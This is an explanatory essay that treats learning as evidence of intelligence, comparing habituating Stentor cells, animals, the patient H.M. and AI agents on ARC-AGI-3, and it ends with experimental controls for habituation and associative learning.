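# Learning Behaviour as an Entry Point to Studying Intelligence in Artificial and Natural Systems

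## What intelligence and learning mean across organisms and machines

Biologists, psychologists and computer scientists all study intelligence, and many of them approach it through learning. An animal, a cell, an ant colony or a computer program learns when it comes to respond differently because of what it has encountered. Learning is practical to study because an experimenter can repeat an event, vary it and record what the system does, and the same procedure works on systems that have no anatomy in common. Researchers who start here treat learning as evidence of intelligence, without having to assume that the two are the same, and much of their work is finding out how strong that evidence is.

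The systems can differ greatly. *Stentor coeruleus*, a trumpet-shaped, single-celled pond organism visible to the naked eye, contracts into a ball when something jolts it. UCSF's *No Brain Required* (2026) describes an experiment in which biologists jostled dishes of these cells once a minute, and over time the cells stopped contracting.

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of computer games for testing AI agents, which are AI systems that choose actions and observe the results. According to *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the paper that introduced the set, the agent gets no instructions and has to infer both how the game works and how to win. *Can LLMs Improve Their Own Harness?* (2026) uses one of the games, FT09, as an example. The agent sees a 64 by 64 grid of coloured squares and a list of available actions. To finish a level, it must infer that certain small patterned tiles specify which neighbouring tiles have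 to match a reference colour and which have to differ from it.

A pond cell and a game-playing agent have no useful anatomy in common, and the cell can't play a game like FT09, but both can change what they do as a result of what has happened to them. We can therefore ask of both how many jolts or actions the change takes, how long it lasts, whether it helps with anything new, and how specific it is. On specificity, *Single-cell analysis of habituation in Stentor coeruleus* reports that a *Stentor* cell that ignores a repeated tap still contracts at a stronger one. Other questions, such as whether the learner is testing a hypothesis, make sense only for the game player, since nobody has a think-aloud record from a cell. *How Humans Learn Unfamiliar Worlds* (2026), a study of people thinking aloud as they played ARC-AGI-3 games, found that people and language-model agents both commonly test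 hypotheses, and that people more often explore without a definite one.

### Learning and its neighbours

For comparisons this wide, the most useful definition of intelligence is the capacity to solve problems or reach goals across varied and unfamiliar conditions. *Mathematics of Intelligences* (Abbas, Alharthi and colleagues), a white paper from a 2024 research programme at UCLA, distinguishes how well a system solves one class of problems from how many different problems it can solve. A program that plays perfect chess but does nothing else does well on the first measure and badly on the second. Some researchers have developed formal measures; *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), for instance, equates efficiency in actions with efficiency in learning.

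Some rival definitions of intelligence include learning. *Studying Habituation in Stentor coeruleus* (Rajan, Chudinov and Marshall, 2023) defines intelligence as a measure of the computational process that facilitates learning, so any system that learns has some intelligence by definition. Under the broader definition, the link between learning and intelligence is a question that evidence can decide.

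Learning is a change in a system's responses that comes from regularities in what the system has encountered. Three other things resemble learning.

Memory is the capacity to encode, store and retrieve information for later use. Abbas and colleagues give the example of paper wasps, which remember the faces of other wasps and so can navigate a social hierarchy. A wasp learns when its encounters with another wasp change how it responds to that wasp's face, and memory retains the change until they next meet.

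Adaptation is a broader term, covering any change that fits a system to its surroundings. Suppose that in a choppy pond the most easily startled *Stentor* cells feed less and leave fewer offspring. After many generations the population would contract less readily, although no individual cell had learned anything. Physiologists also use the word for sensory adaptation, a much faster change in which a sense organ responds less under continued stimulation. This is easy to confuse with habituation, in which the response to a repeated stimulus declines for reasons other than fatigue or sensory adaptation. Biologists who study *Stentor* regard the cells' declining response as habituation. *Mechanisms of plasticity in a Caenorhabditis elegans mechanosensory circuit*, a review of research on the worm *C. elegans*, gives the usual test, which is that a novel or noxious stimulus quickly restores a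 habituated response, whereas only time restores an adapted or fatigued one.

Development is change that occurs as an organism grows. Newborn babies close their hand when something touches the palm, and this reflex disappears with age. De Houwer, Barnes-Holmes and Moors argue in *What is learning?* (2013) that this is learning only if a regularity, such as repeated touching of the palm, made the reflex disappear. If genetically programmed changes in the brain caused it, the baby has matured rather than learned. Researchers would have to vary how often the palm is touched to find out which happened, because watching the reflex fade doesn't reveal the cause.

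### Defining learning from outside and from inside

Researchers disagree widely about how to define learning. Barron, Hebets and colleagues (2015), in *Embracing multiple definitions of learning*, collected more than 50 definitions from psychology, neuroscience, behavioural ecology and computer science. The main division is between definitions based on behaviour and those based on changes inside the system.

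In the inside, or mechanistic, view, learning is a lasting change within the system caused by experience. Michael Domjan's definition, which Barron and colleagues include, calls it "an enduring change in the mechanisms of behavior" that results from prior experience. The outside view is more common in textbooks, where most definitions, as De Houwer and colleagues note, describe learning as a change in behaviour due to experience. The broadest version of this view is in *Learning in Individual Organisms, Genes, Machines, and Groups* (2023), by the psychologists Jan De Houwer and Sean Hughes, who define learning as a change "in the way a system behaves toward a stimulus" that results from regularities in the system's environment. They call this a functional definition because it treats behaviour as a function of the environment and makes no claim about the mechanisms in between.

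"Regularity" here means anything more than a single stimulus or behaviour at a single moment. De Houwer and colleagues classify learning by the kind of regularity that produces it. A single recurring stimulus can produce habituation or sensitisation. Sensitisation is a general rise in responsiveness that typically follows strong stimulation. Two stimuli that occur together, or an action and its consequence, can produce associative learning, as when a rat presses a lever more often because food follows.

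The word "system" matters just as much, since the 2013 version of the definition used "organism" instead. The change allows for some unusual learners, and the Association for Psychological Science's *A Broader Definition of Learning Could Help Stimulate Interdisciplinary Research* describes several. Dehydration can make a maize plant more drought-resistant by altering the activity of its genes so that its cells retain more water. A fish at the head of a school can learn to avoid a shipwreck after repeatedly finding sharks there. The fish at the back avoid the wreck by following, so the school has learned something that most of its members have not. De Houwer is even willing to count evolution as learning by a species. By that standard, the imaginary pond population did learn, though none of its cells did, so a claim about learning means little unless we specify the system. *Machine Psychology*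 applies the same functional approach to an artificial reasoning program.

On most ordinary cases the two definitions agree:

| Case | Functional definition | Mechanistic definition |
|---|---|---|
| A cell stops contracting at repeated jolts | Learning, if the repetition caused the change | Learning, if experience produced a lasting internal change |
| An animal jumps at one loud bang | Not learning: one stimulus at one moment is no regularity | Not learning: the effect is transient |
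| A person walks slowly on a sprained ankle | Not learning: damage caused the change | Not learning: damage is not a change in the mechanisms that support learning |
| An engineer rewrites a robot's program | Not learning: programming caused the change | Not learning: the internal change did not come from experience |
| A rat explores an empty maze and later, once there is food, finds it sooner | Learning, but nobody can say so until the behaviour changes | Learning, from the exploration onwards |
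| A species changes over generations | Learning, by the species | Not learning, if the definition requires an individual with experiences |

The most disputed case is the rat in the maze, which seems to have learned while exploring, although its behaviour showed nothing at the time. De Houwer and colleagues reply that a cause can come well before its effect, so the exploration can still count as the cause of the later change. Lövdén, Hansson and Voits (2026), in *Learning*, call the difficulty "behavioral silence" and think that a purely functional definition captures the product, learned behaviour, but misses the process. They propose a definition that draws on both views, in which a system learns when it processes information from its environment and its properties change as a result, in a way that alters what it could do and how it reacts to that information. They include "could do" so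 that the definition covers the rat.

The mechanistic view has a worse problem when the systems are unlike one another, because it requires an investigator to find the internal change, often without knowing where to look. An AI agent playing FT09 shows how much can hang on this. Training sets a language model's weights, the numbers in its neural network, and these usually stay fixed while the model is in use. A definition of learning as change in connection weights, which Lövdén and colleagues mention as an example of one that risks being too narrow, would imply that such an agent learns nothing during the game, however well it comes to play. The functional definition counts the improvement as learning if regularities in the game produced it. The relevant information sits in the model's input, where researchers call the effect in-context learning, or in notes that the harness stores. (The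 harness is the software around the model that supplies its tools, memory and instructions.)

The functional definition is therefore more useful for a first comparison between a cell and an agent, although learning that leaves no trace in behaviour goes undetected until a test reveals it. The definition also doesn't require improvement. Under Tom Mitchell's standard definition from machine learning, also in the collection of Barron and colleagues, a program learns if its performance on some class of tasks, by some stated measure, improves with experience. A spam filter that starts deleting genuine mail because users keep mislabelling it has learned by De Houwer's definition but not by Mitchell's, because its performance at sorting mail has got worse.

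### A bet on shared principles

A definition that covers cells and programs lets a researcher study both together, but it gives no reason to expect that the study will find anything. Nora Ammann, who writes on AI alignment (the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend), offers a reason, which is that people can learn how to design intelligent behaviour with the properties they want in machines by studying it in existing biological and social systems. Ammann calls this a bet because nobody can be sure that a research approach will work before trying it.

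"Learning Behaviour as an Entry Point to Studying Intelligence in Artificial and Natural Systems" rests on two assumptions. The first is that intelligent behaviour is a real phenomenon that people can observe and investigate, not just a convenient label. The second is that some of the principles behind it hold across scales and substrates (the materials that make up a system, such as neurons, a single cell or silicon). Ammann requires only that these principles be mostly shared. She also expects to learn from comparisons that fail, because where they fail can reveal something that depends on the substrate. As a working example, she cites the biologist Michael Levin, whose group studies how cells collectively build a body and treats this as a kind of problem-solving.

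Learning comes in as her illustration. She sketches how several kinds of system learn, side by side, and calls the result a first draft. She also says outright that she does not equate learning with intelligence. An investigator who measures learning to find out about intelligence is therefore using a proxy: something easier to observe, measured in place of the thing of interest because the two probably vary together. Ammann lists other behaviours that deserve the same treatment, among them:

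- agency, the capacity to act on the world in pursuit of goals;
- modularity, the division of a system into parts that interact more within themselves than with one another;
- robustness, the ability to keep a function going under disturbance;
- self-improvement, a change that a system makes to itself and that raises its later performance or its ability to improve further;
- uni- versus multi-agency, or whether a system is best described as one agent with one set of goals or as several with goals or information of their own.

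Applying the word "learning" to rats, fish schools and maize genes risks leaving it with little meaning. Ammann addresses this with a distinction from the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith, who separated paradigm cases of Darwinian evolution from marginal ones. A paradigm case clearly shows the characteristic features of a phenomenon, while a marginal case shows only some of them, or shows them weakly. A rat learning to press a lever is close to a paradigm case of learning. A species that changes because some of its members leave more offspring is a marginal case, since no individual in it need change. *Stentor* lies somewhere in between. The distinction allows a theory to be exact about the clear cases without drawing a sharp boundary around learning.

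The distinction leaves open who picks the paradigm. A researcher who starts from human learning will find nearly everything else marginal, and Abbas and colleagues say they try to avoid treating humans as the model of intelligence. Ammann would identify the central features by studying many natural systems, which seems right, although somebody has to choose the systems first.

### Three levels of explanation

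The *Stentor* work suggests that single cells and animals learn through similar mechanisms, but the similarity may not extend to computers. UCSF reports that jolts appear to let calcium into the cell, where it triggers an enzyme called CaMKII to attach chemical tags to certain proteins, and that animal neurons use the same enzyme to change the sensitivity of their receptors. Wallace Marshall, the senior biologist on the project, thinks brain cells may have inherited this machinery from earlier cells that could already learn. If so, common ancestry explains the resemblance, and the finding gives no reason to expect anything similar in a computer.

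The computational neuroscientist David Marr held that fully understanding any information-processing system requires describing it at three levels. These levels help specify what kind of resemblance would count, and a cell that habituates can illustrate them.

The computational level describes the problem a system solves. A contracted *Stentor* cannot feed, so its problem is to stop reacting to harmless disturbances while still reacting to dangerous ones.

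The algorithmic level gives the procedure. One simple candidate is a leaky counter: each jolt adds 1 to a running total, the total loses a fifth of its value between jolts, and the higher it stands the less likely the cell is to contract. Just after each of the first three jolts the total is 1, then 0.8 × 1 + 1 = 1.8, then 0.8 × 1.8 + 1 = 2.44, and it levels off at 5. When the jolts stop, the total drains away and the response returns. (The numbers are only for illustration.)

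The implementation level describes the physical parts, which in *Stentor* appear to be calcium, CaMKII and the tagged proteins. In a computer, one line of code could do the same job.

*Stentor* and a neuron are therefore alike at the level of implementation. A program could resemble *Stentor* only in the problem it solves or the procedure it follows, so Ammann's bet depends on these two levels when one of the systems is a machine. Agreement at one level is weak evidence about the others. Marr thought the levels were relatively independent, and Abbas and colleagues point out that nobody yet has a formal account of how an explanation at one level constrains an explanation at the next.

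An investigator who takes the bet has roughly these questions to work through, in this order:

1. Why start from learning, and where does it mislead as a stand-in for intelligence?
2. Does the system learn at all, or does something else explain the change?
3. How quickly does it learn, and how widely does the learning carry over to other tasks?
4. Do two systems that both learn do so in the same way?
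5. Does the system get better at learning, or improve itself?
6. Does it pursue goals?
7. Does it keep working under disturbance?
8. Does it divide into modules?
9. Is it one agent or many?
10. What can a comparison between such unlike systems support, including about minds?
11. How much of the evidence bears on intelligence, and how much on learning alone?

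## Why researchers start from learning, and where it fails as a stand-in for intelligence

A system's performance at one moment doesn't show how much the system worked out for itself. In the 1970s, American arcades let customers play noughts and crosses against a chicken, and the chicken seldom lost. As the philosopher Marta Halina explains in *Kinds of Intelligence*, electronic circuitry chose the moves, and the chicken had learned only to peck a switch when a light flashed. Anyone who judged the bird by its wins was judging a computer program. Watching the training would have shown what the bird had learned, and an observer could then have changed the game to test whether that learning was useful elsewhere.

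Inherited skills can mislead in the same way. A desert ant that finds food hundreds of metres from its nest runs straight home, as if it knew where the nest was. If an experimenter moves the ant before it sets off, it runs the direction and distance that would have taken it home from the original spot, then searches for the nest where it ends up. When a system's responses change because of what an experimenter exposes it to, at least that change wasn't built in by evolution or a programmer.

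Tests of learning also need no language, so researchers can use them on animals such as mice, which can't follow the instructions that begin most IQ tests. Researchers can produce learning on demand, whereas they have to infer imagination or foresight indirectly. The drawback is that so many systems learn that the ability to learn can't by itself be used to rank them. As more systems turn out to learn, investigators have to rely more on differences in how they learn.

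### From Romanes to a definition of cognition

The naturalist George Romanes wanted a rule for deciding which animals have minds. In *Animal Intelligence* (1882) he proposed asking whether the animal learns to make new adjustments, or to modify old ones, in light of its own experience. Reflexes can look purposeful, but heredity can't prepare an animal for the particular events of its own life, so an animal that adjusts to those events is relying on more than inherited mechanisms. He cautioned that an animal that failed to learn might still have a mind but show no evidence of it.

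Much of his own evidence consisted of anecdotes. The American psychologist Edward Thorndike wanted experiments. In work he published in 1898, he shut hungry cats in boxes with food outside and timed how long they took to escape by working a simple catch. The times fell gradually and unevenly over many trials. Thorndike reasoned that if a cat had understood the catch, its times would have dropped suddenly and stayed low. He concluded that the cats were not reasoning and that success had slowly strengthened the right movements. His experiments made learning measurable, but they also gave psychologists a reason to think of it as something less than intelligence.

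Romanes used learning as a sign of a mind. Ginsburg and Jablonka (2021), in *Evolutionary transitions in learning and cognition*, go further and define a cognitive system as one that can learn.

### Four positions

The computer scientist François Chollet, who created the original ARC puzzles, ties learning to intelligence most closely. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), he defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires skills over a range of tasks, given its prior knowledge and experience. His best argument is that a chess program can play well because a programmer wrote a strategy into it, or because a company trained it on more games than anyone could play in a lifetime, so its results reflect the programmer's effort or the company's data. These methods can much less easily give a program the ability to acquire a skill from little experience. But under his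 definition, present competence alone does not count as intelligence, so a surgeon who can no longer learn anything would not qualify even if she still coped with every odd emergency. Chollet could reply that coping with a truly odd emergency means acquiring a small skill on the spot, but then almost any problem-solving counts as learning, and the definition separates learning from the use of existing skills less clearly.

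For Ginsburg and Jablonka, learning marks where cognition begins. Kinds of learning differ in how an animal integrates, stores and uses information, so researchers can use them to classify animals while still seeing what is continuous. Ginsburg and Jablonka recognise five major transitions among animals with nervous systems. One kind of learning they distinguish is unlimited associative learning, which lets an animal link novel or compound stimuli, bridge a gap in time between them, and build new associations on old ones. They find it in almost all vertebrates, in some arthropods such as honeybees, and in octopuses, squid and cuttlefish. (Birch, Ginsburg and Jablonka (2020), in *Unlimited Associative Learning and the origins of consciousness*, also use it to mark the beginning of conscious life, which is a separate claim.) *Transitions in cognitive evolution* contains an objection to all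 proposals of this sort, which is that cognitive capacities depend on one another so heavily that it is unclear what principled grounds there could be for accepting a particular transition. A boundary is also of limited use for comparing the systems inside it. If *Stentor* learns, this definition puts it in the same category as a chess grandmaster and does not describe how they differ.

Ammann's position is looser. She treats learning only as evidence of intelligence, so she wouldn't be refuted by an intelligent system that can't learn or an unintelligent one that can. This makes her position easy to defend, but anyone who holds it has to find out how good the evidence is.

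Many researchers who study animal minds take associative learning as evidence *against* intelligence. Halina calls this the Standard View. On this view, intelligent animals imagine, plan and reason about causes, while unintelligent ones rely on inherited programs and association. Suppose a raven sees food hanging from a branch on a long string, and gets it by repeatedly pulling up a length of string and stepping on it. A proponent of the Standard View would want to rule out trial and error before calling the raven intelligent. The philosopher Daniel Dennett's distinction between Skinnerian and Popperian creatures gives the best argument for this caution. A Skinnerian creature tries actions in the world and repeats whatever worked, so it has to fail for a while in every new situation. A Popperian creature first tries actions in an inner model, so it can avoid a fatal mistake it has never made.

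Halina argues that the division doesn't fit real animals. Newly hatched ducklings that had seen pairs of identical objects later preferred new identical pairs, and ducklings that had seen mismatched pairs preferred mismatched ones. They had learned an abstract relation through imprinting, which Dennett uses as an example of a brittle trick. She also draws on the philosopher Mike Dacey's point that models of association are simple because they leave out detail, so their simplicity is no reason to think the animal's mechanism is simple. Lotem and Halpern (2025), in *Evolution of diverse (and advanced) cognitive abilities through adaptive fine-tuning*, go further and try to explain how advanced abilities evolved through the gradual tuning of basic learning mechanisms, especially those that combine elements into larger chunks.

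The disagreement matters for anyone who uses learning as a proxy for intelligence, because if the Standard View is right, learning by association shows that a cell or a program lacks intelligence.

### Associative learning and planning

In *What can associative learning do for planning?*, Lind (2018) tested the Standard View by simulating two experiments that researchers had interpreted as evidence of planning. In one, Mulcahy and Call trained orangutans and bonobos to get food from an apparatus with a tool. They then blocked the apparatus and let each ape choose between the tool and three useless objects, one hour or fourteen hours before it could use its choice. In the other, Kabadayi and Osvath gave ravens a similar choice, with waits of fifteen minutes or seventeen hours. The useful object was either a stone that released food from an apparatus or a bottle cap that the raven could trade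 with a person. In both studies, the animals generally chose the useful object more often than expected by chance.

Lind's model keeps two numbers in memory. One, *v*, is the estimated value of performing an action in a given situation, and the other, *w*, is the learned value of being in that situation at all. After each action, both move some fraction α of the way towards the value of whatever came next:

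Δ*v* = α(*u*′ + *w*′ − *v*)

Δ*w* = α(*u*′ + *w*′ − *w*)

Here *u*′ is the inborn value of the new situation (food has one, a stone doesn't) and *w*′ is its learned value. Lind set α to 0.2 and the value of food to 6. In this example, all other values start at zero, and the small penalty he attached to each action is left out. On its first training trial, a raven picks up the stone, reaches the apparatus and gets food. The learned value of the apparatus rises to 0.2 × 6 = 1.2. The value of picking up the stone stays at zero, because the apparatus had no value yet when the raven reached it. On the second trial, the apparatus has a value of 1.2 when the raven reaches it, so the value of picking up the stone rises to 0.2 × 1.2 = 0.24. On the third trial it reaches 0.62. Value spreads backwards from the food, and eventually the raven chooses the stone with no food in sight.

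When Lind removed *w*, the simulated animals never came to prefer the tool, because picking it up brought no immediate reward, and the simulated ravens increasingly took a small piece of food instead. With both numbers included, the simulations reproduced the main results, including the ravens' higher scores, which Lind attributes to their longer training and their earlier experience with the useless objects. But the model underestimated the ravens' performance in the stone task, and it did worst on a test in which two new apes got food merely for bringing the tool back. The real apes brought it back on 2 of 16 trials, less often than the simulated apes.

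Lind concludes only that nobody can rule out associative learning as a complete explanation of the results of these two studies. That limited claim seems right, since Daniel Hanus, one of the critics Halina cites, complains that associative models are now so diverse that one could fit nearly any result. Lind's model also can't simulate alternative futures, and this kind of learning doesn't explain some behaviour. *Macphail's Null Hypothesis of Vertebrate Intelligence* describes chicks that, with no prior experience of the problem, got around a barrier by first moving away from what they wanted.

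Even so, the simulations undermine the idea that associative learning is the alternative to intelligence. Under the broad definition of intelligence, the mechanism matters less than the range of problems an animal can solve. The apes and ravens had practised with their tools before the tests, so the two experiments tested a narrow range of problems whichever explanation is correct.

### Intelligence with little new learning

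In 1953 the surgeon William Scoville removed the inner parts of both temporal lobes, including much of the hippocampus, from a 27-year-old man with severe epilepsy. Afterwards the patient, Henry Molaison, known as H.M., could hold a conversation but soon forgot it, and he formed almost no lasting memories of new facts or events. But his IQ did not fall. Scoville and the psychologist Brenda Milner reported in 1957 that it was 104 before the operation and 112 when Milner tested him in 1955.

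H.M. is the clearest case of intelligence surviving a drastic loss of learning, though he had already been learning for 27 years. His case shows that a person can stay intelligent without much new learning, but not whether anyone could become intelligent that way. He also still learned some things. When Milner had him trace a star while seeing his hand only in a mirror, he improved over three days, although he could not remember having done it before. A researcher would therefore have found his learning intact or almost absent, depending on whether they tested only mirror drawing or only his memory for new facts.

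Some language models have a similar profile. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines artificial general intelligence as AI that matches or exceeds the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. It divides this into ten equally weighted components, taken from a standard theory of human abilities. One is the ability to store new long-term memories. GPT-4, from 2023, scored 27% overall and GPT-5, from 2025, scored 57%, but both scored zero on this kind of learning.

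Learning makes up more than a tenth of intelligence on this definition, because the component for on-the-spot reasoning includes working out an unstated rule from feedback, which is also a form of learning, though it needn't last. GPT-4 scored 0 out of 10 on that component, and GPT-5 scored 7.

The equal weights are also open to dispute. Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, asks whether a system that retains nothing between sessions can count as generally intelligent, however well it does elsewhere. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) raises a similar objection, noting that an extreme deficiency in one ability usually impairs a person's overall functioning. The choice of average alone can decide the answer. If we multiplied the ten components together and took the tenth root, instead of adding them up, a single zero would bring GPT-5's total to zero. H.M. is a useful check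 on both approaches because his IQ was above average, yet he needed other people to look after him for the rest of his life.

### Learning with little intelligence

The immune system learns in a fairly strong sense. After an infection or a vaccination, long-lived cells that recognise the pathogen remain in the body, which then responds faster and more strongly to a second infection. The system can do this for a vast range of molecules, including ones that no ancestor ever encountered, but it can use what it has learned only to deal with molecules. A habituating *Stentor* cell has an even narrower range of learning.

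Learning can produce behaviour that looks stupid. *Learning makes animals intelligent* (2016), a press release from Stockholm University about the model that Lind later used, gives the example of a hamster running in its wheel despite having food next to it. The researchers say their model explains this as readily as it explains tool use.

Learning speed is also an unreliable guide to intelligence when comparing species. Lind notes that even if animals share the same associative processes, they may differ in curiosity, motivation, attention and the range of actions they tend to try. A hungry, restless animal will probably press a lever sooner than a placid one that is just as able to connect the lever with food.

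### Do quick learners score higher on intelligence tests?

If learning is a good proxy, individuals who learn well should also do well on other measures of intelligence. In 1946 the psychologist Herbert Woodrow reviewed studies in which people practised a task over many sessions, and found near-zero correlations between their improvement and their intelligence test scores. People who improved a lot on one task also didn't reliably improve a lot on another. Woodrow concluded that intelligence could not be the same as the ability to learn.

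His measure of improvement was the gain score, meaning the final score minus the first. Later psychologists objected that gain scores are unreliable, and a little arithmetic shows why. Suppose the first and final tests have the same spread and the same reliability *r* (how closely two sittings of one test agree), and that they correlate with each other at *c*. The reliability of the gain is then

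(*r* − *c*) / (1 − *c*)

With *r* = 0.9 and *c* = 0.8, this comes to 0.1 / 0.2 = 0.5, so two good tests produce a gain score that is half noise. If true learning ability correlated with intelligence at 0.5, and the intelligence test also had a reliability of 0.9, the observed correlation would be about 0.34. Noise therefore weakens the correlation but doesn't eliminate it. However, people who begin near the top of the scale also have little room to gain, and if they tend to be more intelligent, this can reduce the correlation further, to zero or below. Woodrow's finding is therefore much better evidence against gain scores than against a link between learning and intelligence.

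Studies that measure learning more directly do find a link. In 2003, Louis Matzel and colleagues reported training 56 mice on five tasks, including a maze, an odour discrimination and learning to fear a signal. They chose tasks that placed different demands on the animals' senses, movements and motivation, so a keen sense of smell, for example, would help with only some of them. Mice that learned one task quickly tended to learn the others quickly, and a single factor accounted for 38% of the variation. This is evidence of a general *learning* ability. Whether that ability is intelligence depends on whether it predicts anything besides learning, and researchers have no IQ scores for mice to compare it with.

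Halina cites a 2009 study by Scott Barry Kaufman and colleagues in which associative learning predicted general intelligence, the shared element in people's scores across different mental tests. The prediction held even after the researchers controlled for working memory and processing speed. This result is hard to reconcile with the Standard View, because more intelligent people tended to be better at a supposedly unintelligent process.

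A large study of students seems at first to point the other way. In 2023 Kenneth Koedinger and colleagues analysed 27 sets of data from educational software, covering nearly 7,000 learners and 1.3 million attempts at practice tasks. Lee, Klotz and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting the Regularity of Student Learning Rate*, describe the model they used, which in outline is

log odds of a correct answer = starting level + learning rate × number of earlier attempts

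The log odds are the logarithm of the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong, and both the starting level and the learning rate can differ by student and by skill. The results for a typical skill were as follows:

| | Student at the 25th percentile | Student at the 75th percentile |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts needed to reach 80% correct, when students differ in starting level | about 13 | about 4 |
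| Attempts needed to reach 80% correct, when students differ in learning rate | about 8 | about 7 |

If people learn at nearly the same rate, learning rate can't explain much of how they differ in intelligence or anything else. Simpson, Norberg and Fancsali, in *Replicating an “Astonishing Regularity in Student Learning Rate”*, found the same pattern in more than 15,000 mathematics students. However, they work for the company that makes the software used in the study, and they warn that the statistical model is still very new. *Mathematics Matters or Maybe Not* reports nearly parallel learning curves among general chemistry students.

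The regularity is weaker than it looks. Students using such software practise for very different lengths of time, and many programs move students on once they have mastered a skill, so quick learners have fewer attempts to analyse. Lee and colleagues fitted the same model to 26 of the 27 datasets using only each student's first ten attempts at a skill. The estimated spread in starting level barely changed, but the spread in learning rate rose by a median of 118%. The original spread in learning rate was already about a fifth of the average rate, which is small compared with the differences in starting level but not negligible.

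A more basic problem with the starting level, which Skycak points out in *Critique of Paper*, is that students usually receive some instruction before they attempt the first problem. A student who understands the explanation at once will begin with a high score and then improve at an ordinary rate, so the analysis counts what may be the most intelligent part of the learning as prior knowledge. The conditions were also unusually supportive. Paulo Carvalho, one of Koedinger's co-authors, says in Carnegie Mellon University's *The Myth of the Fast Learner* that the software keeps students actively answering questions and gives them immediate feedback. This support may well narrow the differences between learners, and intelligence is supposed to show when support is absent. The study also included no intelligence test. Overall, it is weak evidence about whether intelligent people learn faster,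 although it is good evidence that well-designed practice helps most students improve at a similar pace.

### When learning is a safe proxy

These failures have identifiable causes, so an investigator can guard against them. The first precaution is to control for prior knowledge by testing the system before any instruction, including the explanation before the first exercise, and finding out what evolution, training data or a programmer has already supplied. Where this is impossible, as it often is with a language model whose training data are secret, a system that seems to learn fast may have seen something similar before.

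The tasks also have to be new to the system, and it should encounter some of them only after it has finished learning the others. If the arcade owner had given the chicken an ordinary board with no flashing light, it would immediately have done much worse. An animal or program that applies what it has learned to a problem with different surface features has shown at least some of the breadth that intelligence requires.

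Finally, the investigator needs to test several kinds of learning that place different demands on the senses, movement and memory, as Matzel did with his mice. H.M. could have looked either normal or incapable of learning if he had been tested on only one task. If only one kind of learning is practical to test, as with most single cells, the result supports a claim about that kind of learning, but a claim about the system's intelligence needs other evidence.

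## Testing whether a system learns

To show that a system has learned, an investigator has to show that a regularity in what it encountered caused its behaviour to change. The procedure is roughly the same for a cell, a plant or a program:

1. Fix the boundary of the learner. It might be one cell, all the cells in a dish, or the dish and everything in it.
2. Name the regularity, such as a tap once a minute or a light that always follows a puff of air.
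3. Choose the response, and decide how to score it, before the experiment starts.
4. Run control groups that get everything except the regularity.
5. Test again after a delay to see how long the change lasts.
6. Repeat the whole experiment, preferably in another laboratory and with scorers who don't know which group is which.

### Habituation

The usual checklist for habituation comes from Catharine Rankin and colleagues, who in 2009 listed ten properties that researchers had found across many animals:

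- The response declines with repetition and then levels off.
- It recovers at least partly when the stimulus stops.
- After several rounds of stimulation and recovery, it declines faster or further.
- More frequent stimulation makes it decline faster or further, and recover sooner.
- Weaker stimuli make it decline faster or further.
- Stimulation can keep having an effect after the response has levelled off, for instance by delaying recovery.
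- The decline is at least partly specific to the stimulus.
- A different stimulus can bring back the response to the original one, which is called dishabituation.
- Dishabituation weakens if the experimenter keeps repeating the different stimulus.
- Some schedules of stimulation have effects that last for hours, days or weeks.

Few experiments test all ten, and the most useful separate learning from exhaustion. Recovery shows that the stimulus didn't permanently damage the animal, but tired muscles recover too. Suppose an animal that has stopped withdrawing from a tap withdraws at full strength from a flash of light. Its muscles must be working, although its touch receptors could still be worn out. If it then withdraws from the next tap, the receptors were working too. The timing of recovery also helps distinguish learning from exhaustion. An animal tired by rapid stimulation should take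 longer to recover, whereas habituated animals recover sooner after rapid stimulation. *Stentor* also recovers sooner after taps one minute apart than after taps three minutes apart.

Habituation is harder to tell apart from sensory adaptation in single cells. In an animal, a researcher can ask whether the change is in the sense organ or further along the nerve pathway. *Stentor* has no nerve pathway, and its memory may well be a change in its touch receptors. Two findings suggest that the change is more than receptor fatigue. An hour or more after the first series of taps, when much of the response has returned, the cells habituate faster to a second series. According to UCSF, habituated cells also pass the change on to their daughter cells.

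Deepa Rajan, Wallace Marshall and colleagues looked for the molecules involved in habituation in *Molecular pathways for learning in the single-cell Stentor coeruleus* (2026), published in *Current Biology*. Animal neurons need new proteins to form lasting memories, so the team expected that blocking protein production would stop the cells from habituating. Instead, two drugs that block it, cycloheximide and puromycin, made the cells habituate faster. The team concluded that *Stentor* stores the memory by modifying proteins it already has. Gadye, in *How a Brainless Organism Learns Using Neuron-Like Machinery*, suggests that the drugs may have freed energy for these modifications. Another possibility is that the drugs stopped the cell from replacing modified proteins with new ones, as it normally would.

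The team also tested the proposed calcium pathway. Wojciechowska (2026) reports in *Pamięć bez mózgu i neuronów* that extra calcium sped up habituation and that KN-93, a drug that inhibits the enzyme CaMKII, slowed it. Experiments like these are better evidence of a cause than measurements of which molecules change during training, though KN-93 also affects other molecules. A drug that weakened the cells could also seem to help them learn, so it matters whether drugged cells still contract in response to a stronger tap.

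### Controls for associative learning

In Pavlovian conditioning, a neutral event comes to trigger a response because it predicts something important, such as food or danger. Sensitisation can look the same. *Challenges and advanced concepts for the assessment of learning and memory function* gives the example of the sea slug *Aplysia*, which withdraws its gill more strongly after a single electric shock to the tail. If an experimenter repeatedly touched a slug and then shocked it, the slug would probably react more strongly to the touch. But the shocks might have made it react more strongly to any touch, without it having learned that touch predicts shock.

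The solution is to give different groups the same events in different arrangements. A paired group gets the neutral event just before the important one. An unpaired group gets both events just as often, but at separate times. Single-stimulus groups get only one of the two. *The interconnection and function of associative memory neurons are upregulated* used paired, unpaired and untrained groups of mice. For 12 days, the paired mice had their whiskers vibrated while they smelled butyl acetate, and they came to move their whiskers in response to the smell alone. The unpaired mice moved their whiskers more in response to the vibration, which the researchers classed as sensitisation.

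As an illustration, suppose a weak tap makes 20% of cells contract and a strong tap makes nearly all of them contract. After training, the experimenter tests every group with the weak tap alone. Here are two possible sets of results:

| Group | Before training | After training, result A | After training, result B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak tap just before strong tap (paired) | 20% | 60% | 60% |
| Weak and strong taps at separate times (unpaired) | 20% | 30% | 60% |
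| Weak tap only | 20% | 10% | 10% |

Result A supports association. The unpaired cells gained 10 points, presumably from sensitisation, and the paired cells gained 30 points more than that. In result B, the strong taps made the cells more responsive regardless of when the taps came, so there is no evidence of association. The paired group has the same score in both results, as does the weak-tap group, so an experimenter who ran only those two groups could not have told A from B.

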